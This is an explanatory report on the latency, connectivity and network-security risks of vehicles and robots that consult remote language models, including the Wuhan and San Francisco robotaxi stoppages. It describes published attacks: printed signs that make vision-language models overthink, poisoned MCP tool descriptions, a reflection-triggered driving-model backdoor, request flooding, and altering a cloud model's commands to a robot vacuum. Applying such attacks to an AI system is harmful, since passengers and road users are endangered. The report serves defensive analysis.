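The drop from 80% to 70% is weak evidence. It would amount to just two extra failures if the team ran each task twenty times, as it did when comparing processors. The processor comparison shows a much larger effect. The arms succeeded 80% of the time when the model took about 60 or 144 ms to produce a set of movements, but only 30% of the time when it took 440 ms. At 440 ms, the arms ran out of movements before the next set was ready. They stopped and started, and often failed to pick up the tape or hand it over.

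Other programs running on the same processor can cause a delay of this size. When Pohland and colleagues ran a mapping program alongside the arm's model, the model took 75% longer under the default sharing method and 230% longer under another common method. An operator who rents part of a shared server may be unable to control what else runs on it.

### Why the slowest answers matter most

Average delay can look acceptable while a few answers arrive dangerously late. Suppose 98 of every 100 answers take one second and the other two take ten. The average is 1.18 seconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres while it waits for a slow answer. If the car sends a request every two seconds, it will get about 36 slow answers an hour. Slow answers also tend to come in groups, because congestion lasts for a while.

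In an obstacle test by Pohland and colleagues, the smallest on-board computer updated the robot's map about as quickly on average as the larger ones, but its slowest updates took up to half a second. The robot avoided the obstacle in 70% of runs with that computer and in all runs with the others.

Engineers describe these slow cases with percentiles. A 99th-percentile delay of two seconds means that 99% of answers arrive within two seconds. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, recommends publishing the 95th and 99th percentiles as well as the median. For systems with deadlines, it also suggests reporting the most deadlines missed in a row. That may be the most useful figure for a moving vehicle, since one late plan is much easier to survive than five in a row.

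### Robotaxis that ask people for advice

Robotaxi companies face a similar delay when their vehicles request help from people, which the industry calls remote assistance. No language model gives the advice, but the companies' figures show how quickly commercial vehicles can exchange data with a distant centre. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long their delays were. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no figure but said a truck should remain safe even if nobody answers its request.

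Waymo did give figures, which it also published in *Advice, not control* (2026). Its median one-way delay is about 150 ms for centres in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad, in the Philippines. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.1 metres in 150 ms and 3.5 metres in 250 ms. These delays cover only transmission. Waymo's letter to the senator puts the average time from request to advice, including the time a person needs to look and respond, at "a matter of seconds", but gives no worst case.

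*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares companies' replies about delays. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 ms to at least 300 ms. May Mobility's delay is usually 100 to 140 ms but can reach 500 ms, and Zoox's can reach 333 ms. At Motional, data takes 300 ms to travel from the vehicle to the remote assistant and 80 ms to return, perhaps because video is much larger than a short instruction. The report cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

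The 300 ms figure should not be applied directly to advice. A remote driver has to steer and brake through the link, whereas Waymo's car keeps driving itself while it waits for advice and often resolves the problem before anyone responds. Waymo states in its letter that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions and that the car checks any advice against the current scene. May Mobility's system, already in commercial use, also blocks expired commands.

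These are the companies' own descriptions, and the on-board check has failed at least once. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. Markey's staff ask whether the assistant had an outdated view of the scene, but they present no evidence that delay was the cause.

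### Making the model write more

Answer length accounts for the largest part of the delay in the worked example, and an outsider can influence that length. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested driving models that reason in text and found that delay rises almost linearly with the number of reasoning tokens. *ChronoPatch* (2026) describes a family of attacks that use up computing time and energy without trying to make the answer wrong. A monitor that checks only whether answers are correct can therefore miss these attacks.

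Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, slowed models down with a printed sign placed about two metres from the camera of a small robotic vehicle in an office. The text led the model to work on a made-up problem unrelated to the scene, and the model kept switching between that problem and the scene. Three models took 2.03, 2.06 and 4.74 times as long to answer. The attacker needed no access to the models' internal workings or to the vehicle's instructions.

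The team also added four such texts to 3,000 road photographs, which slowed responses by a factor of 1.15 to 6.96, depending on the text and the model. Random text had almost no effect, so the content of the sign caused the slowdown, not simply the presence of more words. In one example, a model wrote 115 tokens in 8.2 seconds when the image contained random text, and 714 tokens in 47.7 seconds when it contained the attack.

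The experiment measured how long the models took and did not test whether a moving vehicle crashed. Even 8.2 seconds would be far too slow for steering a car, which covers 114 metres in that time at 50 km/h. The result matters more for systems already designed to wait a few seconds, such as a mission planner.

Gu and colleagues collect many other published slowdowns. None of those in this table involved a vehicle, and the figures cannot be compared because the experiments measured different things.

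| What the attacker does | Part of the delay affected | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alters an image, knowing how the model works inside | Writing | Delay 2 to 24 times as long, depending on the model |
| Alters an image, with access only to the model's outputs | Writing | Delay up to 2.2 times as long |
| Hides decoy problems in web content that the model reads | Writing | Up to 46 times the reasoning |
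| Changes the description of a tool offered through MCP | Repeated tool calls | More than 60,000 tokens and up to 658 times the cost |
| Traps a safety model in a long chain of reasoning | Checking | Delay up to 148 times as long |
| Fills the server's working memory with requests | Queue | First token 20 to 280 times later |

The tool attack is a concern for drones that take commands through MCP because the agents still completed their tasks, so an operator would have seen nothing wrong with the result. A trigger planted during training can also cause delay. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that answers much more slowly when a natural-looking reflection appears in the camera image.

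A large slowdown in one stage may have little effect on the total delay. Gu and colleagues show that if a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total delay, and an attack makes that stage A times as long, the total becomes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. Writing takes 67% of the delay in the worked example, so generating ten times as many tokens makes the whole answer take about seven times as long. Making the 20 ms check ten times as long would add only 13% to the total.

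An attacker may not have to lengthen an answer much to make it dangerously late. By the same calculation, if the model in the example has to answer within two seconds, it will miss that deadline if it writes more than 104 tokens, about 1.7 times its usual 60. The printed sign made all three of Han's models write at least 2.08 times as many tokens as usual.

The most dependable defence is a hard token limit enforced by software outside the model. With a limit of 104 tokens, the answer will arrive within two seconds whatever the sign contains, provided the other stages take no longer than usual. Telling the model to be brief doesn't guarantee this, because the model may ignore the instruction. Existing limits are often much too high. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, in which 1,370 had a maximum of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.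 A tight limit will sometimes cut off a long but legitimate plan, so the vehicle must recognise and reject incomplete plans.

### Filling the queue

An attacker can also slow a shared server by flooding it with requests. Waiting time rises slowly at first, then very steeply as the server approaches its capacity. In a standard queueing model with one server and random arrivals, the average wait is ρ / [μ(1 − ρ)], where ρ is the fraction of the time that the server is busy and μ is the number of requests it can process per second. If each request takes 27.4 ms on average, the wait is about 27 ms when the server is busy half the time, 250 ms at 90% and 520 ms at 95%. An attacker can therefore delay vehicles by adding a small amount of traffic to a server that is already busy.

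Limiting the number of requests per customer can stop a simple flood of requests, but *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can add load without sending more of them. The study looked at systems in which a small model on a device handles easy images and passes difficult ones to a larger model in the cloud. Slight changes to the images made the small model less certain, and the share it passed on rose from 46.3% to 99.9%. In a simulated queue at a cloud server close to its capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other customers became 10.46 times as long. With other patterns of traffic, it became between about 2.3 and 12.8 times as long.

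In the main test, the attacker's images made up half the traffic, so a single hostile device could not have done this to a large service. The test also used image classifiers rather than models that write text. Still, a vehicle that consults a remote language model only when its own model is unsure could have the same weakness.

Reserving capacity for known customers protects them but can shut out other legitimate users. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tested a cap on all requests from unidentified users during a flood of requests from many false accounts. The cap cut the 99th-percentile delay from about 1.7 seconds to 85 ms, but it raised the share of legitimate requests from unidentified users that the server rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%. A fleet operator would therefore want a service that verifies the fleet's vehicles and reserves capacity for them.

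### Slowing the radio link

Selective interference can slow a wireless link without cutting it. If noise damages some of the data, the radio must resend it, and each repeat adds to the uplink or downlink delay. A vehicle can detect this delay by measuring the age of each plan, but not by checking only whether it is connected. Ordinary traffic can slow the link too. Pohland and colleagues found that Wi-Fi delay rose from a few milliseconds on an idle network to tens of milliseconds on a busy one.

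Interference can also affect where a device sends its work. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used weak radio signals to distort the measurements a device relied on to choose a server, so that it chose the one the attacker wanted. That attack targeted the confidentiality of the data, but the same method could in principle delay answers by directing vehicles to a slow or overloaded server.

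### Which jobs can wait

How much delay is safe depends mainly on the task. The figures below for maps, scene questions and robot arms come from Pohland and colleagues, and the robotaxi figure comes from Waymo's letter.

| Job | Delay it can tolerate |
|---|---|
| Choosing a route or planning a mission | Seconds, sometimes longer |
| Updating a map of what is in a building | Seconds to minutes |
| Answering a question about the scene | Seconds |
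| Advising a robotaxi that continues to drive itself | Seconds |
| Guiding a robot arm through a precise task | 100 to 200 ms |
| Avoiding a collision | Usually a fraction of a second, depending on speed and distance |

A ten-second delay matters very little when a drone is choosing which field to survey next, but it is too long for a car deciding whether to brake, so collision avoidance has to run on board. That removes the network delay, but an attacker may still be able to slow the on-board software. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that overloaded a driving system's tracking of nearby objects and led to crashes in about 95% of simulated tests. On-board collision avoidance therefore needs its own limit on computing time.

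Even when a task can wait for seconds, the vehicle or drone needs a safe place to wait. A drone can hover while it waits for a new route, but hovering drains its battery. A car that stops in a motorway lane to wait for advice may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

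## What happens when the connection fails?

A slow link still delivers an answer eventually, but when the link fails, the vehicle has to rely on its onboard systems. Its software may take several seconds to detect the failure.

The best evidence about connection failures comes from two robotaxi incidents, in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026. Nobody has shown that either was an attack or involved a language model. The incidents are relevant because the cars depended on remote help, as a vehicle with a remote model does, and many lost it at the same time.

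### Ways to lose a connection

Connections most often fail because of gaps in coverage, such as when a car enters a tunnel or a drone drops behind a hill. A jammer can deliberately cause a similar gap by transmitting noise on the radio's frequencies. The attacker doesn't need to know a password or understand the messages, but the jammer must be within range. Jamming is so common in Ukraine that both sides control some drones through long optical fibres, which radio noise cannot affect. A crowd of phone users can also overload a cell, and a power cut can shut down a cell site once its batteries run out.

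Other failures happen far from the vehicle, such as when a cloud provider installs a faulty update, a security certificate expires, or an engineer at the operator sends the wrong command. A fault in a cloud service can affect every vehicle that uses it, not just those in a single dead spot.

A vehicle can have a perfect radio signal and still be unable to reach the model, so its software should check that it is receiving valid, recent answers. The software also needs a limit on how long it waits before treating silence as a failure. With a five-second limit, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres before it reacts. A half-second limit makes it react sooner, but it may then treat brief dropouts as emergencies, and braking hard whenever a bridge interrupts the signal is also dangerous.

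Drones have had a version of this timer for years. Autopilots such as ArduPilot and PX4 can monitor a "heartbeat", a short MAVLink message that a ground station normally sends about once a second. If the heartbeats stop for long enough, the autopilot starts whatever lost-link behaviour the operator has set. But a laptop on the ground can keep sending heartbeats while the cloud model it relies on is unreachable. The autopilot can't detect this failure, so a drone that has finished its last command may hover until the battery alarm goes off. Anyone who connects a language model to a drone therefore needs a second timer for the model's answers.

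### Carry on, do less, or stop

The best response to a lost connection is to keep driving or flying. A car whose onboard computer does all the driving loses only the remote model's advice, and a drone that stored its whole mission before take-off can still finish it.

A vehicle that needs the model for only part of its work may be able to continue with fewer abilities. It could slow down, skip the tasks that need the model, or switch to a smaller model on board. The switch can take time. Zhan and colleagues measured one that took 35.7 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about half a kilometre.

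When the vehicle can't continue at all, it should reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can get to by itself. That state depends on which parts still work. A car needs little more than brakes to stop in its lane. Reaching the hard shoulder also requires steering, a view of the surrounding traffic and a gap to move into, and driving to the next exit requires nearly all of the car's systems.

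A car that drives itself can still find the shoulder and pull over after it loses its connection. Stopping in the lane may be the only choice after a steering failure, but it is a poor response to a lost signal. A car that gets its manoeuvres from a remote model loses the ability to find the shoulder when it loses its connection. Its on-board software therefore needs to be able to get it out of traffic unaided, even if it can do nothing else.

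### A car on a bridge and a drone in the air

A car that stops on an elevated road when its connection fails can be hit by other drivers, even though it can no longer run into anything itself. There may be no shoulder to stop on and no pavement for passengers to walk along. A driver following at 80 km/h who takes a second and a half to react needs roughly 70 metres to stop on a dry road. If a van ahead swerves and reveals a stationary taxi 40 metres away, that driver can't stop in time.

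A drone that loses its link usually hovers, returns to its starting point or lands. Suppose a quadcopter with a 25-minute battery has flown 6 kilometres from home at 10 metres per second, which took ten minutes. The flight back also takes ten minutes in still air, so the drone can hover for at most five minutes while waiting for the link to recover, or less if the operator wants a reserve. Against a headwind of 4 metres per second, the return would take nearly 17 minutes, but the battery has only 15 left. The drone then has to land somewhere else, and the longer it hovers first, the fewer places it can reach.

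Each choice has its own hazards. A straight route home may pass through a building, so autopilots can be set to climb first, which uses more battery. Landing immediately is sensible over a field but not over a motorway or a lake. If only the remote model could tell these apart, the operator has to choose landing places before take-off. A fixed instruction such as "return if the link fails" is not enough, because the drone needs to keep calculating on board which choices it still has the energy for.

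### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Chinese internet company Baidu runs a driverless taxi service called Apollo Go, whose largest market is Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars in Wuhan began to stop in the middle of the road. Police received the first calls at around 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang, reporting for the Chinese news service ECNS. Videos showed cars on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing.

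Accounts of how many cars stopped differ by more than a factor of two. *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site 星岛头条, mentions only "dozens". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article from the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技) marking a hundred days since the event, gives 80 to 100. Carscoops (2026) puts the number at around 200. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a traffic police officer said on video that at least 100 cars were affected, which is the closest of these figures to a first-hand count.

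The size of the fleet is also unclear. 星岛头条 reports about 400 cars in Wuhan, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports more than 1,000. Depending on which figures are right, between 8% and half of the fleet stopped. The share would help identify the cause, since a complete loss of the cloud might be expected to stop every car in service, but nobody has published how many cars were on the road that evening.

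Police reported no injuries, but Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, which draws on reporting by Wired, counts at least three crashes. In one, a driver hit a stationary robotaxi after the car in front suddenly changed lanes to avoid it. Another driver's dashcam recorded at least 16 stopped robotaxis within 90 minutes, and other videos show some in the fast lane.

Passengers could open the doors, but getting out was frightening. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) spoke to Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. His trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* adds that lorries were speeding past on both sides and that the car's emergency button didn't connect him to anyone. After almost two hours, the car drove itself to the shoulder. Even then he stayed inside, because he didn't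 know where he could walk to.

That late move to the shoulder suggests that the car's steering and sensors had either worked all along or recovered by then. According to HK01, another passenger said her car gave a fault warning soon after she got in, drove on for more than ten minutes and then stopped on an elevated road. That is normally enough time to leave such a road or avoid joining it.

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that it had suspended rides throughout the city. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story published by The Straits Times and based on unnamed sources, reported that the authorities had then stopped issuing new permits nationwide, so Baidu and other operators could not add cars or expand to new cities. Existing services elsewhere kept running. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les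 incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was allowing robotaxis again by 23 July.

Service in Wuhan took longer to recover. By early August, about four months after the stop, passengers could call cars in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). In one of the three, some users waited a long time and got no car. In November, almost eight months after a fault that had lasted one evening, local officials were still describing road tests in a single district as preparation for a phased return of the commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026).

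### What stopped the cars?

The police blamed a "system failure", a vague term, and called the finding preliminary. An automated message in Lu's car gave the cause as a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University who spoke to Wang, also thought a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. The July article by 凤凰网科技 states as fact, without citing an investigation, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum-risk strategy" that made them stop where they were.

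A different explanation had appeared in the spring. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered the moving cars to stop so they could collect data. Carscoops attributes the same claim to an unnamed source.

If the cars stopped because the cloud connection failed, they relied on it too heavily and should have been able to drive to a safe place without it. If they stopped because engineers sent a command, the connection was working and the cars obeyed a harmful order, so more independence from the network would not have helped. The remedies in that case are stricter control over who can command the whole fleet, testing commands on a few cars first, and an on-board rule that a car must find somewhere safe before it obeys a remote order to stop. An operator would be wise to fix both weaknesses, since either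 could cause the same traffic jam.

No official account has settled what caused the failure. A city transport official promised on 2 April to publish the findings, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. By 5 September, Baidu had still not disclosed the trigger, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), and 虎嗅网's account of 27 November gives no cause either. Since August, Baidu's revised passenger terms have listed network failure, loss of communication, hacking and power cuts as known risks that customers accept when they book.

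### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including the traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo told Reuters, whose report appeared in the Cyprus Mail, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The cars could still drive and reach their operator, but the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the remote workers could not keep up. Replies came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The company suspended its service and resumed it a day later.

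An industry source quoted in HK01 attributes these stops to the same kind of minimal-risk strategy as in Wuhan. Waymo says instead that the cars could handle dark signals, and that some stood still because they were waiting for an answer. The 7,000 crossings better support Waymo's explanation.

An adviser who serves a whole fleet can be adequate for years and then fail within minutes. Suppose, using invented figures, that twelve people answer questions from a fleet of 1,000 cars, and each question takes one person 30 seconds. If every car asks one question an hour, about eight of the twelve are busy at any time and answers come quickly. If a blackout makes each car ask a question after every ten minutes of driving, the fleet initially sends 100 questions a minute, but the staff can answer only 24. Ten minutes later, nearly half the fleet is waiting. Waiting cars ask no new questions, so the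 queue stops growing once about 760 cars are standing still. By then, each car waits about half an hour for an answer.

Demand in this example rises only sixfold. The staffing level was reasonable for questions that arrive at unrelated times, as they usually do when one car meets roadworks and another meets a fallen branch, but in a blackout every car needs help with the same problem at once. A remote language model can be overloaded in the same way. An operator can sometimes rent more processors faster than it can train more people, but other fleets in the same blackout may be trying to rent them too.

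All the cars were sending the same question, so one answer could serve them all. Waymo's fix partly uses this. The company said it was sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark traffic signals more decisively, and revising a confirmation process dating from when its fleet was small. These changes should reduce the number of questions in the next blackout, but they won't help with an emergency that nobody anticipated.

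Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that operators should have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was more worried about an earthquake, which would be harder to handle than a blackout because it could also block roads and damage the phone network. Cars would then need to send more requests for help over a network with less capacity. Both argued that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

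### Why one fault can stop a whole fleet

When vehicles depend on the same remote server, one failure can stop all of them at once. Suppose each of 100 cars carries its own computer, which fails for one hour in every 10,000. A car stops somewhere in the fleet about once every four days, and a tow truck deals with it. If all 100 cars instead depend on one server with the same failure rate, they all stop in the same hour about once every 14 months, and no city has 100 tow trucks waiting. A figure such as "99.99% available" doesn't show this difference, because the average car loses the same amount of service in both cases.

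Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) connects Wuhan and San Francisco, arguing that centralised cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns. This argument fits San Francisco less well, because the cloud kept working there but too few answers arrived in time. Still, in both fleets many cars depended on a single point.

A second problem is that an action that is safe for one car may be unsafe when a hundred cars take it at once. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, reports this argument from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. Traffic can go round one stationary car, but dozens on the same ring road can close it, even to the police and recovery crews who have to move them. No number of single-vehicle tests can reveal this problem. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle lost communication by themselves. This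 would deal with the first problem but only partly with the second, because cars that all head for the same shoulder will still get in each other's way.

When many cars fail at once, passengers can also struggle to get help, because a call centre that can handle one breakdown may be overwhelmed by a hundred. In Wuhan, Lu called for assistance repeatedly, and according to Carscoops, another passenger told the journalist Zeyi Yang that she had needed 30 minutes to reach a customer representative.

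Duplicate equipment helps only if the copies don't share a weakness. A vehicle with SIM cards from two phone companies loses both connections if the companies use the same mast and it fails. Two data centres offer little protection if both depend on one login service, or if an engineer sends the same faulty update to both at once.

On 24 July 2025, SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. The company blamed its internal software, not an attack. Ukrainian forces use Starlink to relay drone video and coordinate flights, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, reported that it was down along the entire front. Crews could continue some missions without their usual video broadcasts because people near the aircraft still had other radio links and knew what to do. A drone that relied on a cloud model for its decisions, and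 on Starlink to reach it, would have had no other link and no one nearby who knew what to do.

### When an attacker wants the vehicle to stop

If a vehicle always stops when it loses contact, an attacker can stop it without breaking encryption or misleading the model. Jamming the signal along one stretch of road might hold a chosen passenger there or block an ambulance's route. Disabling the central service could stop cars across a city. A denial-of-service attack, which usually costs a website's owner money and annoys customers, could leave a fleet's cars stationary in fast traffic.

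The Wuhan incident shows what such an attack might achieve, although nobody has established that it was an attack. If the report about Baidu's engineers is correct, a single command from people with the right access was enough to stop the cars, and an intruder with a stolen account might be able to send the same command. The San Francisco incident suggests a less noticeable method that does not require attacking the network. An attacker who confused many cars' software at once could fill the queue with genuine requests for help. Limiting requests from strangers would not prevent this, because every request would come from a real customer's car.

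If an attacker knows that a drone will fly home when its link fails, they can jam the link and predict where the drone will go. False satellite signals might then send it to the wrong place. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor in 2011 that Iran had captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone this way, by jamming its communications and feeding it a false position. American officials blamed a malfunction, and outside experts doubted parts of the story, so the case does not prove that the method worked, but it does show that the idea dates back to at least 2011.

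Letting a vehicle continue without its link removes most of what an attacker can gain by jamming it, but the operator may then be unable to stop a vehicle that is following a bad plan. A reasonable compromise is to let the vehicle continue only with a plan that it received and checked before the link failed, and only until that plan expires. After that, it should go to the nearest safe place that its own sensors can confirm.

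## What can someone on the network path read or change?

Someone on the network path can interfere with a vehicle's messages while leaving the link working, whereas a jammer can only block them. That person might run the Wi-Fi hotspot a robot connects to, or work for the phone company that carries a drone's data. They may be able to read prompts and plans, alter them on the way, or record them and send them again later. Each of these attacks needs its own defence, and a system can easily have one defence and lack another.

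### Reading, altering and replaying

Suppose a server sends a drone the order "survey the north field". Encryption hides the order and the drone's pictures from anyone without the secret key, but it does not always stop someone from changing the order. Some widely used ciphers scramble a message one character at a time, so an attacker who correctly guesses where "north" appears can change it to "south" without knowing the key. The drone then decrypts a readable order to survey the wrong field.

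Authentication prevents an attacker from changing a message unnoticed. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and attaches it. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ, which they will if the message has been changed. A correct code shows that the message came from someone with the key, but not when it was sent. If an attacker records a nine o'clock order to fly over the north field and sends it again at two, when a crop-spraying plane is working there, the code will still be correct.

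To stop such a replay, the drone has to check that the message is fresh. The sender can include a counter or a timestamp in the authenticated part. A counter lets the drone detect a second copy of an order, but not a first copy that the attacker held back for ten seconds. A timestamp lets it detect both if the two clocks agree. Request numbers, which let a vehicle measure a plan's age by its own clock, also work if the authentication code covers them. An attacker can still block messages despite these defences, so the vehicle needs a safe way to respond when messages stop arriving.

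In *Poster*, a two-page conference paper, Chen (2025) combines all three defences for robots that use remote models. The robot and the server share a secret key. They encrypt each prompt and answer, and add an authentication code that also covers a timestamp. The prototype used a small robot computer, a desktop PC as the edge server and a gaming laptop as the cloud. The protection lengthened the wait for an answer by 1% to 2%, or about 10 to 40 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels at most 56 centimetres in that time, so the added delay is not a good reason to leave messages unprotected. But the only prompt in the test was "hello", and Chen did not try to attack the prototype.

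Checking authentication codes also takes computing time, which an attacker can waste by flooding the server with junk. Chen's messages therefore begin with an encrypted copy of a few bytes from a secret position later in the message. The server checks those bytes first and discards most junk with little computation.

In the same design, the robot sends each prompt to a small model on board, a medium one at the edge and a large one in the cloud, and uses the answer from the largest model that responds in time. This keeps the robot working on a bad connection. It also lets an attacker who cannot read or forge messages force the robot to use the smallest model's answers by dropping those from the larger models.

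### How systems lose this protection

Robots usually reach a cloud model through TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Used properly, TLS encrypts and authenticates messages and rejects replays within a connection. TLS relies on a certificate, a signed document that a server uses to prove it owns its name. If the robot's software doesn't check the certificate, it will set up an encrypted connection with any server that answers, including an attacker's. Developers sometimes turn the check off because their test server has no valid certificate, then forget to turn it back on.

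An attacker can exploit this mistake by giving the robot a false address. The robot finds the model's server by looking up its name in the DNS, the internet's directory, and the owner of a hostile hotspot can reply with the address of their own machine. That machine could send the robot made-up plans. It could also pass each prompt to the real model and edit the answers, which the operator is less likely to notice because the robot keeps working. If the robot does check certificates, it rejects the false server, and the attacker causes only an outage.

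This attack can also work over a mobile connection. In *Breaking LTE on Layer Two* (2019), David Rupprecht and colleagues put a radio relay between a phone and a 4G network and redirected the phone's address lookups to their own server. 4G encrypts users' data but does not authenticate it, so they could change where a lookup went without the key, much as in the example of the two fields. A car or drone with a 4G modem makes the same kind of lookup. 5G can authenticate this data if the network operator turns the feature on.

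The last stretch of the route to a drone, from the ground station to the aircraft, is often less secure than the stretch across the internet. The drone protocol MAVLink neither encrypts nor authenticates messages in its basic form. Each message has a checksum, which reveals damage from radio noise, but anyone can calculate a correct checksum for a forged message. An attacker who can send messages on the link can therefore order the drone to land, and the autopilot has no way to detect the forgery. MAVLink 2 added optional signing, in which the drone and ground station share a key and the drone rejects messages with a wrong signature or an old timestamp. The operator has to set up the key first, and signing doesn't encrypt messages, so eavesdroppers can still read the drone's position.

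ROS 1, the predecessor of ROS 2, has a similar weakness. Gong and colleagues cite a study of robots that were reachable from the internet through ROS 1. Many required no login, so a stranger could list a robot's sensors and motors, read its data or send it control messages.

TLS also protects a message only between the two ends of a connection, and a relay counts as an end. A company firewall that inspects traffic, a service that forwards requests to several model providers, and the edge server all decrypt each message and encrypt it again. Anyone who breaks into such a relay can read and change everything that passes through it. A provider could sign each answer so that the robot can detect any change made along the way. This works for a relay that only passes messages on, but an edge server that turns a plan into commands has to change the message, so the robot must trust that server.

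Household robots have already had these problems. According to Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked*, security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke found in 2024 that a hacker could access the cameras and microphones of Ecovacs robots. One way was to intercept the owner's app traffic on an insecure network. Fortune (2026) reported that a man accidentally gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuums. Encrypting each vacuum's connection does not prevent such access if one person's access rights cover thousands of vacuums.

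In a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography (December 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but no immediate threat to the public. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes a US government warning that adversaries already store encrypted data to read later. A car sold today may still be on the road in fifteen years, so manufacturers need a secure way to replace its cryptography after sale.

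### Between a robot vacuum and its model

Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, tested what an adversary in the middle can do to a robot that takes orders from a cloud model. They started with simulated exchanges on a command line, then used a tabletop version, and finally a commercial vacuum cleaner. They fitted the vacuum with software that detects objects in camera images and a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer that connected it to ChatGPT. The robot and the model exchanged messages in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a person can read and edit.

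The attacker in the experiment had partial knowledge of the system and could read, insert and change these messages. The team tried four attacks, two on the messages to the model and two on its answers. They used ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo as the model.

When the attacker changed the outgoing sensor data, the model received false information about the room. Gong and colleagues mention that the attacker could remove information about obstacles. The model might then send the robot into a chair, even though its plan would have been sensible for the room the altered data described.

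A more direct attack is to change the model's answer. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which the attacker replaces the model's command to stop cleaning with one to continue. The attacker could also falsify the feedback to the user. A robot vacuum that keeps cleaning does little harm, but replacing a car's command to stop in the same way could kill someone.

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that a remote attacker can get past the robot's safety protocols, override its motor commands and deceive its user. In their experiment, the attacker could read messages from the start, so the results show what happens once the protection has failed, but not how often it fails or how hard it is to break.

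All three models are now old. A more capable model might detect the attack on the sensor data, but only if the attacker left a contradiction, such as a chair that has vanished since the last message or a list of objects that does not match the camera image.

No improvement to the model can stop the attack on the answer, because the attacker changes the answer after the model has produced it, and the robot acts on whatever message it receives. The model might detect from the next status report that the robot is still moving and repeat its order to stop, but the attacker can change both the report and the repeated order. Nagaraja and colleagues list such altered status reports among their threats. The defence has to be on the robot, which must reject any answer that fails authentication. The robot can also refuse dangerous movements regardless of who ordered them.

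Another approach is to monitor the traffic for signs of an intruder. Gong and colleagues describe a system for a military ground robot in which neural networks learn the normal pattern of messages and flag departures from it in real time. This may catch an attacker whose messages look unusual, but it could miss one who sends a normal command, such as telling a vacuum to "continue cleaning".

Language models also help attackers produce convincing messages. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes Net-GPT, an attack tool for drone networks that uses earlier traffic to predict the next message. It generated packets with 95% accuracy and stayed between the two sides of the connection for 30 minutes without an expert's help. A forged packet fails, however natural it looks, if the drone checks for an authentication code that the attacker cannot calculate. Operators should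 therefore authenticate commands before they spend money on detecting unusual ones.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the words in a message but not its length or timing. Many language model services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. The ciphers that TLS normally uses add the same number of bytes to every message, so the size of each packet reveals the length of the token inside. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites work by Weiss and colleagues, who used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of a chatbot's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

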